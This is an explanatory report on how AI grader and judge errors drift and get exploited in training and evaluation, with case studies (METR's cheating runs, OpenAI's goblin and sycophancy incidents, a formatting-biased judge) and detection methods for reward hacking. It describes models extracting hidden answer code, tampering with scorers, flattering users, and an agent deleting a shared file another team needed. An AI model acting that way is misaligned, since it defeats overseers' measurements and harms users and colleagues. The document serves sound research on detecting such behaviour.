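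The table covers runs in which only the judge changed. Each run used 200 anchors, with one anchor rescored every five answers, and a guard window of 300 answers.

| Judge change | Texts | Largest change in a criterion's average | Verdict "judge" | Verdict "system" | Median delay, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | Replies | +0.07 | 60 of 60 | 0 | 498 |
| Different model | Summaries | +0.07 | 50 of 60 | 0 | 555 |
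| Stricter prompt | Replies | −0.15 | 57 of 60 | 3 | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | −0.23 | 60 of 60 | 0 | 205 |

When nothing had changed, the anchor test gave a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs on each set of texts. Li compared it with an ordinary significance test on the most recent anchor scores, repeated after each new score. That test gave false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams of replies and 67% of the unchanged streams of summaries.

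The two zeros for the different model are weak evidence because the live monitor detects only falling scores. A more lenient judge can't trigger it, and the rise in the opening example wouldn't either. The anchor test detects both rises and falls.

The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the live scores too. With a guard window of 50 answers instead of 300, 10 of the 60 runs on replies wrongly attributed the drift to the system. The only drawback of a wider window is that it takes longer to reach a result when the system is the cause.

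Having too few anchor scores was a much bigger problem. Li also simulated a judge that became harsher by 0.25. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 answers, the change was wrongly attributed to the system in 48 of 60 runs on replies and 58 of 60 on summaries. With 200 anchors and one rescored every five answers, this happened in 0 runs on replies and 5 on summaries. The live monitor had usually raised its alarm before enough anchor scores had arrived.

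Under Li's rules, the correct verdict is "judge" when both the judge and the system change. This is reasonable because an alarm that relies on a changed judge proves little, but it leaves any decline in the system unconfirmed until the developer recalibrates the judge. When only the system got worse, the monitor identified the decline in 41 of 60 runs on replies and 56 of 60 on summaries.

The anchor test can also miss a changed judge, because it compares averages. After the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average correctness score moved by less than 0.01, although the two judges gave different scores to 30% of the replies. A new judge that only ranks the texts differently, one of the changes Zhang and Yang describe, could pass the test.

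The 10% limit assumes that the developer knows the old judge's average exactly. That was true in Li's simulation, which reused stored scores, but a real judge often gives a different score when it scores the same anchor again. An error in the average looks like a small permanent change in the judge and could eventually set off the alarm. A developer can reduce this error by having the judge score the anchors several times at the start.

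### Twelve essays and a withdrawn judge

A provider made a change during Sunkavalli's preregistered audit of essay judges. He ran the judges through Amazon Bedrock, a hosting service, where several of the model names were aliases, which the provider can redirect to a different model. As a precaution, he set aside 12 essays and planned to have every judge score them at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection. He used temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation in a model's output. If a judge's scores on these essays shifted, he would halt collection and discard the affected data.

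The check caught the withdrawal of a judge rather than a shift in its scoring. After the Portuguese essays and before the English ones, the provider restricted Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model, and the service refused all 12 requests. Sunkavalli kept its Portuguese scores and, following his registered plan, added no substitute. Sonnet 4 had completed only one earlier check, 2.8 minutes before its last Portuguese score, so there is no evidence that it was stable before then. Refused requests are easy to notice, but 12 essays would probably be too few to reveal a small change in severity.

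He had also registered a "silent drift" hypothesis, which predicted that upgrades would change a judge's severity but not its agreement with human marks, so the drift would not show up in agreement statistics. He measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, and treated changes smaller than 0.02 as equivalent to no change.

| Upgrade | Change in marks (positive is more lenient) | Change in weighted kappa, 90% interval |
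|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Severity changed as he had predicted, but agreement also changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. He therefore rejected the hypothesis, although only its claim about agreement had failed.

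Weighted kappa usually falls when a judge's marks move further from the human ones, but a constant difference between the two sets of marks doesn't affect their correlation. From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25, while the correlation with human marks rose from 0.51 to 0.53. In the other four pairs, the correlation changed by at most 0.03. A developer who tracked only correlations would probably have missed all five changes in severity.

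Monitoring weighted kappa works, but less efficiently than comparing the marks directly. With 20 essays, it would detect the 133-point change 77% of the time, compared with at least 86% for a direct comparison, which also gives the size and direction of the change. All five pairs were upgrades between named versions, so they can't show how often a provider changes the model behind an unchanged name.

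### What a version record holds

A usable record of a grader version includes the model's name, everything else that can change a score, and the material needed to compare that version with the next.

| Item | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights, or dated snapshot, with provider and access dates | The same name later refers to a different model |
| Full prompt | A change of wording looks like a change in the answers |
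| Rubric and its weights | Answers gain or lose marks because the criteria changed |
| Sampling settings, reasoning setting and output limit | Scores become noisier, or the judge's reply stops before the score |
| Parsing code and fallback rules | A change in formatting raises or lowers the average |
| Anchor scores for each version | Nobody can tell how far the scale moved |
| Raw answers and raw judge replies | Nobody can rescore old answers or investigate a strange result |
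| Training steps that each version graded | Nobody can trace a learned habit to the grader that rewarded it |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file does. Only someone with a model's weights can calculate their hash, so users of a hosted judge have to rely on the provider's names. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) records that in July 2026 the alias "deepseek-chat" referred to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and "gemini-flash-latest" referred to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without that note, a later reader couldn't tell which models produced the results.

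Sunkavalli's audit shows why the prompt, the rubric and the settings should be recorded separately. When he reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges' ranking by severity hardly changed (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it much more (0.56). Asking for one overall mark instead of five shifted some judges' marks by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, but it caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks.

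Parsing rules can change individual scores even when the judge stays the same. The five Portuguese criteria allowed only multiples of 40, so a mark of 100 fell halfway between two permitted values. Sunkavalli's program rounded it down to 80, but a program that rounded up would have recorded 120. Rules for handling replies with no readable score can also change the average. Suppose a program gives 0 to the 5% of replies that contain no readable score, and the others average 0.80, making the overall average 0.76. A new judge that always follows the format would raise it to 0.80, even if its judgments were identical.

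An output limit can cause such unreadable replies. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* reports that Gemini Flash's reasoning, unless the user switches it off, uses up the output allowance and cuts off the reply without warning. The researchers stored every call, so others can recalculate the paper's figures without paying for new replies.

### One set of attempts, three results

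The rule for what counts as a success is also part of the grader version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

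| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, even though the model and its attempts are the same. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the second row. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. A chart that counted cheating as failure for one model and as success for the next could show a huge improvement that came entirely from the change in scoring.

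### Why two reward curves cannot be joined

Changing the grader during training causes a similar problem. In an invented example, version 1 grades the first 400 steps of a run and version 2 grades the next 400. The developer also has version 2 rescore saved answers from earlier steps.

| Training step | Average score, version 1 | Average score, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
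| 800 | not scored | 0.72 |

A joined curve would rise from 0.50 to 0.70, drop to 0.62 when the grader changes, and end at 0.72. The second half would seem to have gained only 0.02, but it gained 0.10 on version 2's scale.

Subtracting 0.08 from every score in the first half would close the gap at step 400, but it would lower the starting score to 0.42, while version 2 gives the step 0 answers 0.48. The apparent gain over the full run would then be 0.30 instead of 0.24. A constant correction fails because the policy's answers changed between steps 0 and 400. If the policy learned to exploit an error that only version 1 makes, the two versions will disagree more about its later answers than its early ones.

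The developer can plot scores from the two judge versions as separate curves, or use one version to rescore saved answers from the whole run. The same applies when developers keep updating the reward model during a run, because every update creates a new version.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide for technical staff who test language models. *NIST's Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as preliminary and voluntary. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

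*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives more specific advice. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep the logs of both the judge and the model under test, and to record the model version, provider, exact code version, prompt templates, and sampling and scoring settings. It also advises them to number each version of an evaluation and to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they compare models.

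This advice covers most of the record above, but the guide is about testing. A team that uses graders in training would also have to record which training steps each version of the grader scored.

### The cost of records and the limits of pinning

Rescoring is cheap. Sunkavalli's audit used 110,571 calls and cost about $460, or 0.4 cents per call. At that price, it would cost about $2.50 for an old and a new judge to each mark 100 anchor essays three times. In Li's set-up, the 240 anchor scores for a stream of 1,200 answers would cost about 37 cents. The full monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live answer, and a version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the system.

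Neither figure includes human labels. At two minutes per answer, one person would need almost seven hours to label 200 anchors. Storage costs little, even for training. If a pass produces 320,000 answers of 3,000 characters each and as many judge replies of 2,000 characters each, storing them as plain text takes about 1.6 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger obstacle for a live service, because users' conversations may contain personal information that the company shouldn't keep.

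Pinning a judge means requesting one fixed version by name, but some providers don't offer this. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered dated snapshots through its interface in April and May 2026, while Anthropic and Google did not. Anthropic had used dated names for earlier models, such as claude-3-opus-20240229. The paper therefore treats its agreement figures for judges without dated names as measurements from those months only.

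A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted model services from 10 providers every hour for over four months, requesting a single token each time and checking whether the probabilities the model assigned had shifted. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 services, and 34 of the changes were on open-weight models. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. These shifts show that something in the model or the way it ran had changed, but not that a judge's scores would have moved noticeably.

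The international network's guide lists likely causes, including quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory), software bugs and changes in a provider's configuration. It also warns that outputs can vary at temperature 0, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Running an open-weight judge locally prevents changes by a provider but not software bugs, so the anchors still need rescoring after each software update.

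Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that users of hosted models block an update until it passes tests for the specific risks of their application. In exploratory trials across several model versions, such tests found regressions that overall measures missed. If the provider changes a model without changing its name, users can't block the update, and the tests can only reveal the change afterwards.

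Providers also retire old versions, as happened with Sonnet 4. A retired judge can't score new anchors or check an old result, so the developer has to collect enough anchor scores from the judge while it is still running to compare it with a replacement that may not exist yet.

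## What developers and users have observed in deployed models

Most of what is known about grader errors in commercial models comes from the companies that trained them. A company chooses which cases to publish, usually after users have noticed something odd, and it rarely trains a second model without the suspect reward for comparison. These accounts show that some grader errors get past release tests and into products, and how developers have traced them, but not how common such errors are.

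### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, but these mentions became more common from one model to the next.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin". Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the word a few times asked them to include it. Its use had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time.

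The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. This personality, "Nerdy", came with instructions to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

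The instructions could explain part of this, and so could the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore examined the training, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

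That percentage is a share of datasets, and OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the score difference. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creatures in 16 of them. If creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would happen only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

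It is less certain that the words themselves raised the score. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could test this by removing the creatures from the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. Either way, training would make goblins more common, because it makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely.

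OpenAI doesn't say what kind of grader produced the Nerdy reward. A few lines of code can't measure playfulness, so the grader was probably a reward model or an LLM judge.

### How the habit spread to other settings

The Nerdy reward applied only when the training prompt asked for that personality. But all the personalities share the same weights, so an update that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others too. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions had tripled with the prompt, for example, they would have roughly tripled without it, from a much lower level.

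OpenAI also proposes a second route, through reused answers. Developers often use one model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If the reward makes goblins more common in those answers, some of the examples will mention goblins. A model trained on them can pick up the habit without being rewarded for it, and its own answers may then be used as further examples.

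A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the root cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with a Nerdy setting, and employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that hides the habit without changing the model's weights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which is to avoid creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the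 user's request.

GPT-5.5 is good evidence that removing a product feature doesn't remove the behaviour trained by its reward. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning on reused answers passed the behaviour on, because OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning still used the Nerdy reward. Measuring how much the reused answers contributed would require training a model without them.

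The case is also unusually easy to study, because anyone with access to the logs can count how often the word "goblin" appears. Habits such as sounding too certain or agreeing too readily are probably under-represented among published cases, since there is no single word to search for.

### Thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

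According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several rewards in training, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. No user had rated the answers the model wrote during training, so the reward presumably came from a model that predicts such ratings, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

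According to OpenAI, the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A hypothetical example with two rewards shows how this can happen even if no grader changes its scores.

| Reply | Primary reward | Ratings reward | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
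| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With the first set of weights, training favours the frank reply. With the second, it favours the flattering one.

A more accurate grader would not have solved this problem, because the error lies in using the rating as a measure of quality. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, a grader that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward agreement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, similarly said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

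Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, gave generally good results. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

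The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn those ratings. A flattering model could therefore do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training. The offline evaluations didn't depend on the ratings, but they didn't test for sycophancy thoroughly enough to catch it. The testers' unease was the only warning independent of the ratings, and OpenAI overruled it.

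OpenAI then changed its release process. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. The company added tests for sycophancy and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The goblins still appeared in several releases after these changes, but delaying a launch over them would have been hard to justify.

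How much of the sycophancy came from the ratings is unknown. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, and it has not published results for a version trained without the ratings reward.

### A judge that accepted wrong answers

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) gives a much more detailed account of a research run on a small model that was never a product. GPT-4o, which was a product, graded the model's answers using a long prompt that OpenAI had written for its SimpleQA benchmark.

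Su's team was trying to train models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at the others, not studying reward hacking. It trained each of four models on four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs. In one run, the team trained Qwen3-4B only on questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and used GPT-4o to compare each response with the known answer. For about 400 steps, the model scored around 5% on SimpleQA, which was not in its training data. Then its score jumped to about 95%. No other run had a similar jump.

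The team searched the responses for the correct answers. At the end of training, on 150 SimpleQA questions, the judge accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. For the starting model, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. A text search misses correct answers in other words, but that can't explain why the judge's marks rose while the matches did not. (Su calls these figures a cleaner snapshot than the training curve but doesn't explain why they are so far below 95%.)

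The judge's mistake was systematic. When the team reran it five times on the same responses, it accepted between 32% and 34% each time. The responses' appearance had changed. The policy had begun to write longer responses with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of invented background. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

To test whether the layout caused the higher marks, the team asked GPT-4o to restructure responses without changing their answers, then had the judge mark them again. It repeated the test with a second OpenAI model doing the restructuring. The table shows the share of responses the judge accepted.

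| Policy and questions | Original | Restructured by GPT-4o | Restructured by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Exploiting policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Starting model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Exploiting policy, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Restructuring helped the starting model every time. Su argues that it did little for the exploiting policy because that policy already used the layout the judge favoured. Three of the four results fit this explanation, but the 10-point gain on SimpleQA does not. A strong model might also have corrected some answers while restructuring them, despite its instructions, and Su doesn't report whether correct answers became more common. Given this test, the judge very likely favours structured layouts, but the table may overstate how strongly.

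Testing the policy on unseen questions did not protect the team, because the same judge marked the answers and the policy's skill at satisfying that judge carried over.

The team replaced the grading prompt with a five-line one that has the judge check only whether the response means the same as the correct answer. They also lowered the judge's temperature from 0.5 to 0. Su writes that the team has since trained many more models without seeing the problem again.

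That record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the new prompt solved the problem. The old judge led to an exploit in one of 16 runs. If the new judge were just as vulnerable, another 16 runs would all look normal 36% of the time, and it would take 47 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Marking the saved responses again with the new prompt would have tested it more directly, but Su doesn't report doing this. The new prompt also still shows the judge the question, and Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out made graders much harder to fool.

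### DeepSeek's choice for reasoning

Some developers try to avoid learned graders wherever a program can do the job. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The rewards for R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, came from fixed rules. A program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones, ran tests on code, and checked that the model had marked off its reasoning in the required format.

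DeepSeek's technical report on R1 gives two reasons for leaving out learned reward models. These models may be vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes extra computation and complicates training.

DeepSeek avoided reward models only when training R1 to reason. To train it to write well and behave safely, the company used reward models trained on preferences. According to a longer version of the report, published in *Nature* in September 2025, it used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. This was a form of early stopping, which DeepSeek adopted because it had found in its own runs that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

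DeepSeek has since changed its learned grader but still uses one, and DeepSeek-V4 pairs rule-based checks with a rubric-guided grader. OpenAI also describes its training in 2025 as combining correctness with softer qualities such as helpfulness.

### Agents that exploit the scoring program

Fixed rules fail in a different way, because a model can exploit bugs in the scoring code or interfere with the task's set-up. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores on software tasks by doing this. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted.

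A bug in a scoring program is easier to repair than an artifact in a learned grader. A programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and confirm that the exploit no longer works. GPT-4o's preference for headings when it acts as a judge is spread across its weights, so there is no single line to correct, and an answer that benefits from the preference may look like ordinary writing. Tampering with a scoring program also usually leaves a readable record of commands, whereas a policy can drift into exploiting a learned grader without any sign of an attempt to cheat, as with the goblins.

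The broadest public comparison of how often models cheat is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026 by Gray Swan, an American company that tests AI systems. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table shows some of the rates.

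| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between these rates mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gray Swan's press release (2026) gives the lowest rate as 0.7% rather than 0.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

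Faisal's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, which had no scoring code or judge to exploit, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It met that goal by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

A second benchmark gives quite different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on it, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, followed by Gemini and DeepSeek models at 75% and Grok at 78%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok on both benchmarks, which is some reassurance about the ranking. The rates depend on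 the tasks, what counts as cheating, and the instructions. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that simply telling a model to do its own work can sometimes help.

Gray Swan's results avoid some of the weaknesses of the company accounts. Gray Swan, an outside organisation, gave the same tests to many models. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and it publishes every result. It says it pays for its public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

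The rates don't show which graders a developer used or whether those graders were sound. A model may cheat because its training rewarded it for exploiting faulty test scripts, but the benchmark records only the behaviour. A low rate also doesn't rule out other habits learned from a flawed reward model or judge. An agent that never touches a scoring script can still flatter its users, which Gray Swan measures in a separate sycophancy benchmark, and neither benchmark would detect a verbal habit such as mentioning goblins.

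## Checks that show a grader has become the target

In the cases above, people usually discovered a grader's error by noticing an odd habit in a finished model. A developer who looks for such errors during training can still stop the run, repair the grader or return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy).

### The gap between two judges

The most direct check is to compare the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's reference scores, as *Rubric Dropout* does on a benchmark that the policy never trains on. The invented scores below show two possible results.

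| Training step | Training judge | Reference judge, no hacking | Reference judge, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Without hacking, the reference score stays 0.20 below the training score, perhaps only because the reference judge is stricter. With hacking, the gap grows to 0.37, and the reference score falls after step 200 while the training score keeps rising. A constant difference in strictness can't produce that pattern, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. *Rubric Dropout* therefore draws conclusions only from the gap's growth, not its size. In its 8B medical run without dropout, the gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points.

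The gap between the training grader's scores and the reference judge's can grow even when the model isn't exploiting the grader. If the reference judge gives only half as many extra marks for the same improvement, the gap will grow while the answers get better. A falling reference score is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a widening gap. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures hacking by the difference between the scores of an insecure verifier and a secure one, but many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with faults that the insecure verifier's tests missed.

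As in the gold-model experiments, the gap between the two judges' scores can't reveal an error that both make, so the reference judge should come from a different model family. The comparison is also valid only if neither judge changes during the run, and scoring the same set of anchor texts throughout can confirm this.

*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that this test can't rule out a reference judge whose errors change as the policy changes. For example, a judge that unfairly marks down long answers would give a policy lower scores as its answers got longer. Late in the 8B science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, so the judge may have seen many unfinished answers. Unfinished answers are worse, but the remedy might be to raise the limit rather than improve the grader.

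Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Checking 1,000 answers every 20 steps in a 600-step run takes 30,000 calls to the reference judge. If each call used 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the calls would cost about $720 in total at the prices listed in the paper.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

The exploitation rate of Mahmoud and colleagues also depends on reference judges. It takes at least 900 frontier-model calls per check, since three judges each grade answers to 300 prompts. The team therefore proposes a second measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. It shows how much the policy's answers still depend on having the rubric in the prompt, and the developer calculates it in four steps:

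1. The policy writes 10 answers to each of 300 test prompts, with the rubric included in its instructions.
2. A program calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer when the rubric is present.
3. The program repeats the calculation for the same answers without the rubric.
4. It subtracts the result of step 2 from that of step 3 and averages the differences over all the answers.

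In symbols,

Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

where ℓ is the log-probability per token. Δ is usually negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in front of it. If ℓ_with is −0.9 and ℓ_without is −1.2, Δ is −0.3, and the rubric makes a typical token about 1.35 times as likely. If training raises Δ to −0.1, that factor falls to about 1.11. The policy now writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

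This plausibly works because the policy tries to meet the criteria when it can see them. Early in training, its ordinary answers become more like the ones it gives when it sees the criteria. When it starts to exploit the verifier's mistakes instead, the two stop converging or move apart.

In all four main runs, Δ correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97. Δ and the reference score peaked within 100 training steps of each other, while the training verifier's score peaked at the last check or the one before it. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, someone watching only the training score would therefore have had no reason to stop, even though the reference score had already peaked. The pattern also appeared with 14B and 32B policies, and the researchers found that longer answers did not explain it.

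The timing of the peak is better evidence than the correlation, since any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will be highly correlated. An error of 100 steps would have made little difference in the medical run, where the reference score fell by only 0.02 in the 200 steps after its peak. But each set-up had only one run, so it isn't clear how reliable the timing is.

Each check requires 3,000 new answers and access to the policy's probabilities, which a developer training the model already has. But it can't detect a bad rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as verifier, Δ kept rising towards zero until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting model's answers. The policy had learned to satisfy a rubric that had the wrong criteria.

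### Planting a known error in a judge

Developers rarely know when hacking begins in a real training run, so they can't easily tell whether a check gave its warning on time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known error to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One marks the answer against the rubric, and the other looks for a feature that has nothing to do with the task. The policy receives

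training score = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. An answer with a rubric score of 0.5 that earns the bonus gets 1.0, as much as a perfect answer without the feature. The rubric judge may have biases of its own, but because the program records both parts separately, the researchers can see exactly how much the policy gains from the planted one.

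They tested four biases. The lexical bias rewarded certain words or phrases, such as "empower", and the tone bias rewarded warm, reassuring closings. The format bias rewarded a three-part structure, and the self-praise bias rewarded statements that the answer was good or met the requirements. They trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, with one bias per run. Six of the eight runs led to hacking. The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench did not, perhaps because those features were too rare for the policy to discover.

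The researchers define the start of hacking as the first step at which the average training score exceeds the average rubric score by a set amount and the feature appears in a set share of the answers with the highest training scores. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with differences of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the reference onset and used the earliest and latest results as the ends of an interval. The onset is therefore a reasonable convention rather than an exact moment. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the interval covers 142 steps.

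### How easily a policy finds and uses an error

A bias is more *discoverable* if hacking starts earlier. Wang's team compared when hacking started with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20 of 100 successful answers contain the feature, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 50 of 150 unsuccessful answers contain it, the odds are 50 to 100, or 0.5. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. A ratio of 1 means it is equally common in both.

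| Planted bias and dataset | Odds ratio | Reference onset (interval) | Onset found by the team's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Tone, HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Lexical, VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |

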